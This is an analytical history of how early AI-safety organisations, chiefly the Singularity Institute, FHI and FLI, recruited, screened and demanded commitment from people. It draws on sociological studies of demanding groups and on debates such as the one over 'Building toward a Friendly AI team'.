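Under one of the five, which Yudkowsky called Independence, people had to take on a great deal with nobody in charge of them. If every other Singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on alone. He illustrated it with three imaginary people. Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Carol doesn't have to obey Bob, and Bob doesn't have to be grateful to Alice, because each of them is using the others to pursue a goal they already had.

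Yudkowsky admitted that the idea was controversial and that it remained to be seen how well it would work. Its weakness is that people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. If Alice thinks Carol's AI is unsafe and Carol doesn't, Bob can't work out from their shared goal whether to switch it on. The Singularity Institute itself had a board of directors from early on.

In 2000 the movement also asked people for willpower but had little work to give them. Yudkowsky conceded that activism might, for the moment, mean waiting for something to do. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, edited by Gordon Worley, advised newcomers to educate themselves first and then look at a to-do list. Worley explained that Singularitarians wanted to find the few people who could help, ideally by writing code for a seed AI, rather than spread their ideas to everyone.

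### Volunteers, donors, academics and signatories

By 2004 the Singularity Institute had more for supporters to do. It held an online chat for volunteers every Sunday evening to plan the week's work, which included writing, designing web pages and promoting the institute. Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name in the institute's first bulletin, including Christian Rovner, who had made progress every week for eight weeks.

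The bulletin also lists nine donors for March and April, one of them anonymous. No name appears on both lists, so at most one of the nine volunteers also gave money in those months. Emerson asked everyone who agreed with the institute in principle to give regularly, even if they could afford only $10. But people seem to have chosen between giving time and giving money, and the institute accepted either.

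Volunteering could also lead to a more serious role, as it did for Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director. The institute told volunteers with the right skills that they might be able to start work on its AI project immediately, part-time or full-time.

A researcher at FHI made a larger commitment, but one that other academics would have recognised. FHI's short contracts were less risky than they sound, because its researchers published and could take their publication record to another university. Members of a secret team would not have that protection. The longer they stayed, the bigger the gap in their published work would be, which would give them a practical reason to stay even if the team never asked them to promise anything.

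People who sign open letters give little more than their names. They do not have to agree with the whole text, and Emad Mostaque signed the 2023 call for a pause without agreeing with all of it. The main risk is to their reputation, and it is smaller when many respected colleagues sign too.

### The case for lasting commitment

In June 2012 the Singularity Institute explained why its Friendly AI team would need more than an ordinary contract. The argument in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* is very short, but it can be set out in four steps:

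1. Members of the team would learn things about AI design that would be dangerous in careless hands.
2. A member who left would take this knowledge along.
3. Hedge funds and Google could offer them much more money than the institute could.
4. The team should therefore admit only people so committed to reducing AI risk that no such offer would tempt them away.

The premise about money was true of a charity with an income below $1 million a year. But the conclusion equates staying in a job with keeping a secret, and someone could leave for Google without revealing the design, or stay for life and still talk about it. One commenter suggested studying people who had held government security clearances and then moved to private employers, to see whether they had abused what they knew. This was a good suggestion, because governments have had to let thousands of people with dangerous knowledge change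 jobs.

Another commenter pointed out that a person who left could do harm either by helping a rival build an unsafe AI or simply by no longer contributing. Every employer has to accept the risk of losing good staff, so only the danger that the person will help a rival justifies an exceptional demand.

Several readers thought the demand was a mistake. One called it naive, because a former team member working at Google might warn the institute if Google did something dangerous, or tell it about work inside the company that showed the institute's theory was wrong. Another agreed, and thought the institute's best chance of success was to influence whoever was likely to build advanced AI. Victoria Krakovna later gave this view some support by working at DeepMind after co-founding the Future of Life Institute, though she had no secret AI design to protect.

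Which side is right depends on what the person knows. A design that would let Google build a dangerous AI a year sooner is a lot to give away for a friendly contact there. But the contact is worth more than the secrecy if the team has no such design, as was the case in 2012, when there was no team.

Another objection was that the institute wanted people who were both deeply committed and unusually rational, qualities that can conflict. A commenter argued that a highly rational person would think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would be quite uncertain and ready to change their mind. The commenter would have preferred team members who strongly suspected that every idea had flaws, since they would look harder for those flaws.

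The institute could reply that it wanted devotion to a goal, which gives people every reason to abandon a plan that won't achieve it. This is a fair answer if the plan is mistaken, but much less reassuring if the goal is, for instance because the danger is smaller than the team believes. If a team accepts only people who have given up good careers for the cause, every member would find that mistake painful to admit.

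Devotion can also conflict with honesty. One reader was sure the institute would rather have someone who would lie to keep AI risk low than someone who always told the truth. A donor or an outside researcher would have good reason to prefer the truthful person.

Perhaps the most damaging comment was that, by its own standards, the institute should not be trying to build an AI if its plan for safety relied on perfect secrecy and commitment from even half a dozen researchers. Nobody can guarantee that six people will stay committed for the next twenty years. A team therefore needs a protection that works even after a member loses faith, such as giving each person only part of the design. But the institute's supporters had argued that each designer of a mind had to understand most of it.

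### Why a group might make membership costly

Sociologists and economists have studied demanding groups for decades, mostly churches and communes. In the study that started much of this work, Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, compared American utopian communities of the nineteenth century. She distinguished three kinds of commitment:

- **Continuance:** members keep their roles because leaving would cost them too much. Communities encourage this through sacrifice (giving something up to join) and investment (putting in what one can't take out again).
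- **Cohesion:** members are attached to one another. This comes from renunciation, which means loosening ties to outsiders, and from communion, which means living and acting together.
- **Control:** members accept the group's rules as right. This comes from mortification, in which people give up part of their old sense of who they are, and from surrender to the group's authority.

Kanter found that successful communities, which she defined as those lasting at least 25 years, made more use of practices that encouraged these processes. Later scholars criticised this measure because it ignored why people had joined and whether the community was achieving its aims. The criticism is especially serious when applying her findings to AI safety, since a team could stay together for 25 years without making AI any safer.

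In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) explained why rational people might join a group with strange and seemingly wasteful rules. He treated a religion as a club whose members enjoy it more when the others take part more. A hymn, for example, sounds better when everyone sings. Free riders, who turn up but contribute little, make the club worse for everyone else.

The club wants to exclude free riders. It can't easily measure each person's effort, but it can see whether people wear odd clothes or give up alcohol. A rule requiring such things puts off those who care little about the club. It also makes life outside the club less rewarding for those who remain, so they put more into the club. The rule itself produces nothing useful, but members may still be better off because they are surrounded by more active people. Iannaccone extended the model to non-religious groups, including communes,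 political parties and work groups.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory. They gave people money to divide between a private account and a group. They multiplied whatever went to the group, so everyone did best if all of them contributed, but each person could gain by holding back and sharing in what the others gave. People could also choose among groups, and in the "high sacrifice" groups they kept less of each dollar they put in their private accounts. Free riders tended to avoid these groups. The people who joined contributed more, even though they were strangers with no shared faith, because they had less to gain from holding back.

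In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the researchers found no such pattern among secular communes.

Sosis later took part in a study of university fraternities. Some fraternities demanded much more of their members than others, but this did not explain why trust among members was higher in some. The researchers suggested that secular groups lack the repeated rituals and supernatural beliefs that make such demands effective in religious groups.

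But religion may matter less than these results suggest. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analysed 454 modern American communes and found that being religious had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other differences. Survival did vary with a commune's size, its age and whether it owned land. Earlier studies had mostly compared religious and secular communes without such adjustments. The finding doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, because Bader and his colleagues tested whether religion helps a commune survive, not whether strict rules help a religious one.

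None of these studies covered an AI safety organisation, so applying them to one is an inference. The Singularity Institute was secular, so the evidence from communes gives little reason to think harsher demands would have helped it last. A critic who sees it as a religion in disguise should expect such demands to have helped more.

Iannaccone's model also fits AI safety imperfectly because a safe AI would benefit people who did nothing to help, and no membership rule can exclude them. Strict rules can protect only what members enjoy among themselves, such as good discussion and reliable colleagues. Yudkowsky was trying to protect these when he screened people for the Singularitarian list.

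People in this milieu also faced a stigma that no organisation had imposed. In 2004, someone who told friends or colleagues that a machine might soon kill everyone risked looking foolish. This would have discouraged casual supporters, much as a strange dress code does. The stigma weakened after well-known scientists signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2015. Joining then became easier for more people, and it was weaker evidence of how much someone cared.

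### Intensity or numbers

A rule that helps one kind of organisation can harm another. Suppose, for example, that a group has ten members. Five give it 20 hours a week each, and the other five give 2 hours each. The group gets 110 hours a week, an average of 11 per member.

The group now introduces a requirement, such as a long compulsory meeting, that is as much of a burden to each member as giving up 4 hours a week. The casual members decide that belonging isn't worth this much and leave. The five who remain still give 20 hours each, or 100 in total. If the meeting takes time they would have spent on the work, they give only 16 hours each, or 80 in total.

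| | Members | Average hours of work | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requirement | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| After, if members attend in their own time | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if the meeting replaces work | 5 | 16 | 80 |

A small research team might happily accept this loss. Someone who works on a difficult design for 2 hours a week can hardly keep up with it, and still has to learn the group's secrets. If everyone must stay in agreement with everyone else, the number of pairs to coordinate falls from 45 to 10, a drop of 78%. The team loses about 9% of its hours, or 27% if the meeting replaces work.

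The same rule would seriously harm an awareness-raising body. If the body wants signatures, a casual supporter's name counts as much as a devoted one's, and it would lose half its signatures under the rule. Casual members may also know people the devoted members will never meet.

If the requirement also had Iannaccone's other effect, making outside activities less attractive, the five who stayed might work longer. They would need to give 22 hours each to bring the group's total back to 110. That seems possible for a team whose members enjoy the work, but the group would still have only five signatories instead of ten.

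The calculation also assumes that casual members stay casual. McBride (2015), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, challenged this assumption for religious groups. A newcomer who contributes little may gradually become attached to a church and later do a great deal for it. In the invented group, if one casual member had eventually given 20 hours instead of 2, the total without the rule would have risen to 128. Anissimov's two years as a volunteer suggest that the Singularity Institute benefited from being easy to join. Even a strict team may want a looser group around it to recruit from.

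### The charge that it was a cult

Critics have often compared the Singularity Institute's circle to a religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He interviewed Yudkowsky the same year, and by his own account the interview did not go well. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan gave Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of intelligent people with preposterous beliefs.

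Singularitarians did resemble religious believers, since they hoped for endless life and feared the end of the world. But a prediction about AI can sound like scripture and still be true, so it has to be judged by the reasons for it. Calling a group a cult also makes an accusation about how it treats its members, which Horgan's comparison doesn't address.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky admitted early on that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He also promised to keep his sense of humour and never excuse bad thinking because it served the cause. Worley gave similar assurances in the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*. He wrote that the Singularitarians' elite consisted of ideas rather than people, that most Singularitarians attached little emotion to their beliefs, and that they would admit it if critics showed them a problem they could not answer.

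Such statements don't prove much, because members of a cult might sincerely write the same things. The institute's treatment of people who disagreed is better evidence. When Bill Hibbard attacked its whole strategy in 2003, it asked him to draft a regulation, though he still ended up with a low opinion of its supporters. In 2010 Ben Goertzel publicly rejected the institute's central claim but remained an adviser. A group that demanded surrender, in Kanter's sense, would probably have thrown him out.

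There is also little sign that supporters gave up their ordinary lives. Volunteers met once a week in a chat room, some donors gave $10 a month, and the institute did not ask either group to leave their jobs or families.

Some of Yudkowsky's own testimony is more troubling. He wrote that people who imagined a superintelligence vividly enough began to reshape themselves in its image, and could try to remove parts of their personalities they recognised as merely human. This is fairly close to what Kanter called mortification. Yudkowsky also reported that he no longer felt the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffered, because he was working to end all suffering. A belief that brings this much relief is hard to give up, even without pressure from others.

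He went further in a passage about the possibility that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Even this, he thought, might be a goal that everyone could share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He hoped to avoid this outcome and much preferred one in which people lived. Still, a stranger who read the passage would have had good reason to ask who was supervising the people who planned to build the AI.

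In 2012 a commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* thought that paying established academics to write papers would be "less cultish" than assembling the team. The word "cultish" fit the proposed team better than it fit the chat room and the $10 donors, because the team would have combined secrecy with lasting loyalty, and perhaps with dependence on a single thinker. The institute never assembled the team, so nobody found out how it would have treated a member who changed their mind.

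## How each form found its people

An organisation can recruit people who are already qualified or train people who nearly are. Recruiting is faster, but it works only if qualified people exist and the organisation can reach them. Training takes years, and trainees may leave before they can do useful work.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could mostly choose from philosophers and scientists whom universities had already trained. An awareness-raising body chooses well-known people to speak or sign, and tries to win the support of everyone else. The small AI team had the hardest search, because no university taught people to build a safe AI. The Singularity Institute therefore first advertised for geniuses and later planned summer camps for school pupils.

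### The search for seed AI programmers

The Singularity Institute competed with companies for the few people who wanted to build a general AI. In February 2002, Goertzel (2002) told the SL4 mailing list in *New Novamente team members sought* that his company had a fairly complete mathematical design, in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, and needed people to help build it. He was "not terribly optimistic about finding any". That December, Voss (2002) advertised in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* for one or two people in Los Angeles to design and run training tasks for his company's AI. He offered a little cash and a share in the company, which the Singularity Institute, as a charity, had no shares to match.

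Yudkowsky's advertisement, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", dates from about 2002 and appeared on SL4's wiki. Several readers recalled it in 2009 in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a LessWrong post about a different programme. One remembered several pages explaining that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Another said that non-geniuses could donate, or try for a limited number of places for ordinary programmers.

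These two grades of programmer had some reasoning behind them. In July 2001 Yudkowsky had written that coding an AI would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that only a clearly defined part could go to a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer.

In May 2004 Emerson sent readers of the institute's bulletin to the same advertisement for the team's requirements. The institute wanted people who knew software engineering and cognitive science, and asked readers to suggest anyone suitable. By September 2005 there was a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees", where Michael Wilson argued for a lone designer before Corwin took the argument to SL4. But the team did not grow much beyond Yudkowsky and Wilson.

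The advertisement probably spared Yudkowsky some hopeless applications, but it also put off people the institute could have used. One reader in 2009 felt he was being told that "only the cool kids can play with us". Others had concluded that the institute wanted only donors and brilliant programmers. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing only the final programming team, and that the text needed updating. He added that Anna Salamon, who ran the newer programme, could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

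Readers also made fun of a line saying that the team would probably write its AI in Java, a language widely used for business software. Yudkowsky explained that in 2002 he had expected a much larger program and wanted a thoroughly tested language. By 2009 he thought that anyone who could write an AI at all could write it in C, because "AI is not a coding problem". The institute had set an extremely high standard for programmers before deciding that programming was not the main difficulty, and by 2012 it was looking for mathematicians.

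### Six criteria and five steps

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, set out what kind of mathematician it wanted. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* gives six main criteria, each with a reason:

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent, with mathematical skill at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics |
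| Trustworthy | Work on AI architecture could become more dangerous if it spread |
| Altruistic | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands |
| Hard-working and determined | The problem was very difficult |
| Deeply committed to reducing AI risk | A member who left would take dangerous knowledge along |
| Unusually rational | The team had to avoid philosophical confusion and work well together |

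Muehlhauser thought that almost nobody on Earth might meet all six, especially because of the requirement for commitment. The institute would therefore have to create what he called "superhero mathematicians". His rough plan had five steps:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of these.
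5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was even harder to change through training than the other qualities, so the institute had to look for it first. It could then teach the people it found about AI risk and see who cared. He thought some training in altruism and trustworthiness might also be possible, but the plan relies mainly on choosing people who already have them.

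A three-month trial is a reasonable way to find out whether someone can do the mathematics and get on with the others, but a poor test of whether they will keep a secret for twenty years. As one commenter pointed out, people may be trustworthy in one situation and not in another, and a guest on a short trial has a strong incentive to behave well.

### Is an Olympiad medal a good test?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, to which each country may send a team of up to six. It appealed to the institute because someone else had already tested the contestants. Yudkowsky had explained that the professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for evidence of talent and of how fast someone learned.

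Several readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* thought the institute was obsessed with the contest. One had won a medal in an international science Olympiad after putting off the first round until it was almost too late. This reader thought the questions had been fairly easy and saw no sign that the medallists were especially determined or altruistic. Two former teammates had said they were studying medicine for the money.

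A related objection was that contests reward the wrong kind of mathematics. Contestants solve short problems designed to have a solution, whereas researchers choose their own problems and may work on one for years without knowing whether it can be solved. A doctoral student who had been to the informatics Olympiad said that contest skills did not necessarily help with building a body of work or predicting which line of research would succeed. Another reader quoted a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who compared contests to spelling bees, in that good spellers are somewhat more likely to write well but the champion may have no talent for writing.

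The best defence came from a teacher at SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted pupils. This was apparently Paul Christiano, an Olympiad silver medallist and research associate of the institute. He wrote that until people start serious research careers, contests produce far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability. He added that most people as able as the medallists have no medal, and that he considered himself a marginal medallist who could easily have missed out.

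Someone proposed judging candidates by their original research instead. But few school pupils have the chance to do any, and when they do, it is hard to tell how much of the work is their adviser's. Waiting until candidates have a research record also means competing with universities and companies for people who already have careers.

Whether a medal is a good test depends on what the test is for. A summer camp with a few dozen places can use a test that misses most talented people, as long as the pupils it picks are good. The same test is a poor way to search for people when there may be almost none, because the one suitable person may never have entered a contest. A medal is also evidence for only one of Muehlhauser's six criteria.

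It gives little evidence of philosophical ability, which the institute also needed. In 2012 many of the open problems in Friendly AI were still philosophical, because nobody had stated them precisely enough for a mathematician to solve. The commenter who had asked who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher also wondered why the institute wasn't looking for a more even balance of mathematical and philosophical skill, or for both in every recruit. He was almost certainly Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, since he mentioned having written Dai's essay *Shut Up and Divide?*.

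Dai then asked how to find philosophical talent. Nobody had a test for it. One person mentioned a man who ran summer programmes in philosophy, but did not know how much progress he had made.

Another reader suggested choosing problems that were safe to publish and inviting whoever solved them best to work on the dangerous ones. This seems a better test than a medal, because candidates would do a sample of the real work and anyone could try. The institute would still have to judge their character.

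### How many people would be left?

A rough calculation shows why the institute expected to find so few. If 3,000 young people win Olympiad medals over ten years and the institute reaches 10% of them, it reaches 300. If it then persuades 10% of those to work on AI risk and judges 20% of the remaining 30 trustworthy enough for a secret project, it has 6 people.

All of these figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on each rate:

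| Change | People left |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| Reach 50% instead of 10% | 30 |
| Persuade 2% instead of 10% | 1.2 |
| Judge 50% trustworthy instead of 20% | 15 |
| Double all three rates | 48 |
| Halve all three rates | 0.75 |

Doubling any one rate doubles the result, so the institute should work on whichever rate is easiest to raise. Reaching more people mostly takes money and effort, and in 2012 there was plenty of room for improvement. A gold medallist commented that in the 20 years since the contest, nobody had got in touch about a project that needed mathematical talent. But a silver medallist from the informatics Olympiad had heard from many companies, mostly in quantitative finance and technology. The institute could easily write to such a person, but would have to persuade them to turn down much better pay.

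Six is also only an average. If each of the 3,000 medallists independently had a 0.2% chance of getting through, there would be about a 6% chance that two or fewer did.

The last rate is the hardest to guess because the people who find AI risk convincing may differ from other medallists. If they tend to be careful and altruistic, the institute might trust half of them and end up with 15. If they are mainly excited about building something immensely powerful, it might trust only 5% and end up with one or two.

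This matters even more with a long list of criteria. Suppose one medallist in ten meets each of the other five criteria on Muehlhauser's list. If the five qualities are independent, the expected number of medallists who have them all is 3,000 × (1/10)^5, or 0.03. If the same people always have all five, it is 300. If half of those with the first quality also have the second, half of those also have the third, and so on, it is about 19.

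So the claim that almost nobody qualified depended heavily on how often the same person has all these qualities, and the institute had no data on that. If Wei Dai was right that very rational people were less likely to seem deeply committed, few people would have both of those qualities. The hope was that training could help people develop both, by teaching them to reason better and giving them a problem worth committing themselves to.

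### Essays, a website and a novel

Yudkowsky's main attempt at such training was his writing on rationality. In 2003 he planned a book to attract talented people, but he ended up writing hundreds of essays about common errors in reasoning and how to avoid them, which he published on the blog he shared with Robin Hanson. In 2009 these essays became the core of the new LessWrong website. He hoped that people who learned to think clearly about ordinary questions would also think clearly about AI.

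LessWrong's users were not supposed to discuss AI until after April 2009. The institute exempted one of its own posts, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, because it was urgent. The post sought help with academic papers on AI risk and with teaching materials on rationality. The institute was therefore recruiting through LessWrong before users could openly debate the institute's main concern there.

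The most unusual recruiting tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. In his version, Harry was raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky later told Scientific American that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. A story could let readers feel what it was like to use a rule of probability, rather than just explaining the rule.

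*Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012) describes the novel as one of the institute's best ways to reach young mathematicians and programmers. Muehlhauser believed a surprisingly large share of people in university mathematics and computer science departments read it, but gave no figures. He wanted to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments.

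He also thought of sending bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Yudkowsky had contributed to. One reader warned that unsolicited books would look like spam from a crank. Another said they would have been glad to get one, because a book from Oxford University Press looked respectable and would be less creepy to receive than a Bible.

The novel avoided this problem because people chose to read it and passed it on to their friends. It also filtered its readers to some extent, since finishing it took patience and an interest in Yudkowsky's ideas. But a reader could enjoy it for years without wanting to work for him.

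One complaint in 2011 was that years of blogging had not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. The institute did not claim to have a team. It told GiveWell (2011) that it was still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which could cost several million dollars once it had the right people. It liked to keep a small surplus in case it met "great people" it wanted to hire.

### The Visiting Fellows

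The institute also invited people to live with its staff for a while. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong users stayed in a large house in Santa Clara, California, and worked on projects to reduce existential risk. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. The institute would pay for room and board, and for flights if necessary, but would provide no other stipend. It advertised again the following May in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

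Salamon's advertisement was almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's. She required only that applicants could get things done, seriously tried to be rational and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was a bonus, as were a legal background, skill at designing websites and extraversion.

She knew of more than one brilliant person who had never contacted the institute because they weren't sure they were good enough. "Let us be the one to say 'no'," she wrote. She reasoned that reading an extra application takes little time, while missing a good applicant is a serious loss. That holds as long as there aren't too many applications to read. Soon after the call went out, she had received 19 emails and was already behind on her replies.

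Two of the summer's guests described their stay in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One, a software developer from Sweden, had spent five weeks of his holiday at the house, working on papers, the Singularity Summit's website and *The Uncertain Future*, a website that let people put probabilities on future events. He had since returned and seemed to have found a programming job nearby, which would let him donate some of his pay and join more of the institute's projects. The other had come back as a volunteer and was mostly helping to write academic papers.

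At least 2 of the 15 returned within a few months, and others may have come back without mentioning it in the comments. Neither of the two was yet a paid Friendly AI researcher, but the institute gained a regular helper and probably a donor. Yudkowsky's advertisement might well have put both of them off, because each had worried beforehand about not being good enough.

The call also attracted people at a much earlier stage, including an 18-year-old high school dropout who asked what skills would make him useful in a few years. Salamon advised him to practise weighing evidence fairly, to study mathematics, physics, programming or perhaps analytic philosophy, and to learn to get on with people and finish what he started. She warned that people who reason badly can do harm by acting on grand conclusions. He might never join the institute, and giving such advice to every reader like him would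 have taken a lot of her time.

### Camps and workshops

In 2011 the institute's circle tried more formal training with the ten-week *Rationality Boot Camp*. One interested reader calculated that ten weeks at the pace of basic military training (11 hours a day, six days a week) would come to 660 hours. He wished the organisers well but doubted they had a plan for all that time.

SPARC was much shorter and for younger people. It ran from 6 to 13 August 2012, cost roughly $30,000 and taught rationality to high-school pupils with exceptional mathematical ability. Muehlhauser said there would be no classes on existential risk, but he expected the camp to draw talented pupils towards effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. The organisers relied heavily on contest results and wrote directly to many of the pupils they wanted, and this filled the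 places.

Muehlhauser gave three reasons for concentrating on young people: they were more open to radical ideas, not yet tied to careers, and better at inventing new mathematics. The first two are plausible, but readers disputed the third.

One reader pointed to Edward Witten, a physicist famous for his mathematical work, who was then 60. Another cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Simonton, which found that mathematicians produce most in their late twenties or early thirties and much less later, though the average quality of their contributions does not fall. The same reader then remembered other studies that favoured the middle-aged. Muehlhauser said that the institute was not closed to older people.

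Another reader asked why the institute needed its own camp. The reader argued that existing camps already taught a lot of mathematics, with experienced teachers and more money, so the institute could recruit their former pupils later. Muehlhauser replied that those camps did not teach the same things or put pupils in touch with the institute. But three of the seven leading summer programmes were still running when SPARC began, so some of the pupils it most wanted would have had to choose between SPARC and one of those programmes.

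A camp for school pupils is also a slow way to staff a research team. One commenter on the plans for the Friendly AI team estimated that such recruits would need another 5 to 10 years before they could do basic research. By that estimate, a 17-year-old who attended SPARC in 2012 would have been ready between about 2017 and 2022. Muehlhauser saw those years as time to interest pupils in rationality and existential risk, which makes sense only if dangerous AI is at least that far away.

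The mathematics workshops, which began in November 2012, were for people who could already do research. The first had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They spent a week on how a formal system could reason about the truth of its own statements. Such workshops resembled the proposal to set safe problems and invite the best solvers back. They also let the organisation and the researchers try working together before anyone changed jobs.

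The workshops helped to address the complaint of 2011. Nate Soares, a Google software engineer who had discovered LessWrong, attended one in December 2013. In 2014 he left Google to become a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worried in 2012 that Google would hire away its staff. He became MIRI's executive director in 2015. Benja Fallenstein, another workshop participant, also became a full-time researcher there.

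Muehlhauser had been a LessWrong reader too, so the site helped supply two executive directors as well as researchers. These were still few people for several years of essays, and far too few to staff the team he had described. MIRI also hired them to do research it mostly published, so secrecy and lifelong loyalty mattered less.

Counting MIRI's staff misses some of its effect. Christiano, for example, never became one of its full-time researchers, but he later led AI safety work at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. An institute that cares about the problem should count that as a success, whereas a secret team that had trained him would have had to count his departure as a loss, or even a danger. It is hard to judge how much credit MIRI deserves, because he was already an exceptional mathematician and might have found the subject without it.

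### University panels and invited guests

FHI seldom had to train school pupils to become researchers. A PhD, unlike an Olympiad medal, was evidence that a candidate had spent years learning to do research and had finished at least one long project. Appointment panels could also read the candidate's papers and ask other academics about them. Because FHI published its work, it did not need to know whether a philosopher would turn down an offer from Google ten years later.

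The disadvantage was that a panel recognises the kinds of ability universities already reward. Yudkowsky had no degree and would have had little chance of getting an ordinary academic post, even though FHI's researchers took his ideas seriously enough to publish and debate them.

FHI partly made up for this with its contracts of two or three years, which were in effect much longer versions of the three-month trial Muehlhauser planned. When it had more money, FHI also set up a programme to train young researchers.

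The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had an easier task. The researchers who came to its Puerto Rico conference or signed its 2015 letter were already established, and FLI did not have to train them, employ them or trust them with secrets. It received nearly 300 applications for its first research grants and funded about one in eight.

Money and the attention AI was getting by 2015 partly explain the contrast with Muehlhauser's search three years earlier. But FLI also asked far less of its applicants. A computer scientist could take a grant for two or three years, do one project on safety and go back to other work. FLI had no need to apply Muehlhauser's test of commitment, which many of the applicants would surely have failed.

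### Who entered the field

These ways of recruiting affected who joined the field. Long essays on reasoning, a novel popular with mathematics and computing students, and a camp that selected pupils by their contest results attract much the same people, who tend to be young, good at abstract problems and happy to read a lot of English online. People with experience of government, business or running a large organisation were less likely to come across the subject this way.

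Salamon seems to have noticed this in 2009. Her list of desirable qualities included any difference from the typical LessWrong user that made an applicant more likely to notice something the group was missing. She also wanted people who had managed others or successfully run large events. But she advertised on LessWrong, where most readers were fairly typical users.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined a later stage of this process in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single AI safety community. This community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions. Its members then took their ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

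If this is right, newcomers often learn what counts as a good argument in the same places that recruit them. That makes it easier for them to work together, but a mistake in the early essays could spread to a whole generation of researchers. Wei Dai worried about a team with only one philosopher, and a field where most people learned from the same few writers has a milder version of that problem.

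The study describes a community with far more money and more routes into it than the Singularity Institute had, so it can't show how much of this culture came from LessWrong. By 2015, academics could also enter the field through FLI's grants. The recipients had trained in ordinary computer science, economics and law departments, and many had become interested in AI without needing the institute's essays.

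## When one organisation tried to do all three

The Singularity Institute combined all three forms of organisation. It looked for people through essays, fellowships and camps. Between 2006 and 2012 it also ran a yearly conference, wrote research papers and still intended to build a safe AI.

Most organisations mix these kinds of work a little. Advising the British parliament, for example, caused FHI no trouble. The Singularity Institute is a harder case because its three roles called for different behaviour. A team that builds an AI should keep its designs private, a research institute should publish, and an awareness-raising body should get as much attention as it can.

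### How the aims piled up

The institute kept adding projects after the first Singularity Summit in 2006. In the summer of 2007 it started a blog and a series of interviews with researchers, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That September it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. In 2008 it took on summer interns and supported the launch of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI. In 2009 it added LessWrong, the Visiting Fellows and *The Uncertain Future*.

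It also rewrote the statement of purpose on its tax forms three times:

| From | Stated purpose, in short | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | |
| 2007 | Develop a safe, stable, self-modifying general AI | Mostly the wording |
| 2010 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, support research and a research community, and otherwise help humanity survive new technologies | Other people's research, and dangers besides AI |
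| 2013 | Make sure smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building it | Awareness and advice, with building moved to the end |

The last part of the 2010 statement could justify almost any useful project. The 2013 statement is the only one that explicitly covers all three forms, but by then the institute had given up much of its other work. So the statements are better evidence of what the institute wanted to be free to do than of what its staff did.

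### What it was doing in February 2011

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute in February 2011. He asked them to list everything it was doing:

- Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet.
- Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality.
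- Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications.
- Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on general AI.
- Murray was running the Fellows programme, whose guests were studying how to model friendliness in an AI and what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's future.

The institute also had to organise the Summit, and it was about to replace the Fellows programme with a rationality boot camp. Nobody on the list was building an AI. The theorists were still asking questions such as how a program could keep changing its own code while keeping the same goal.

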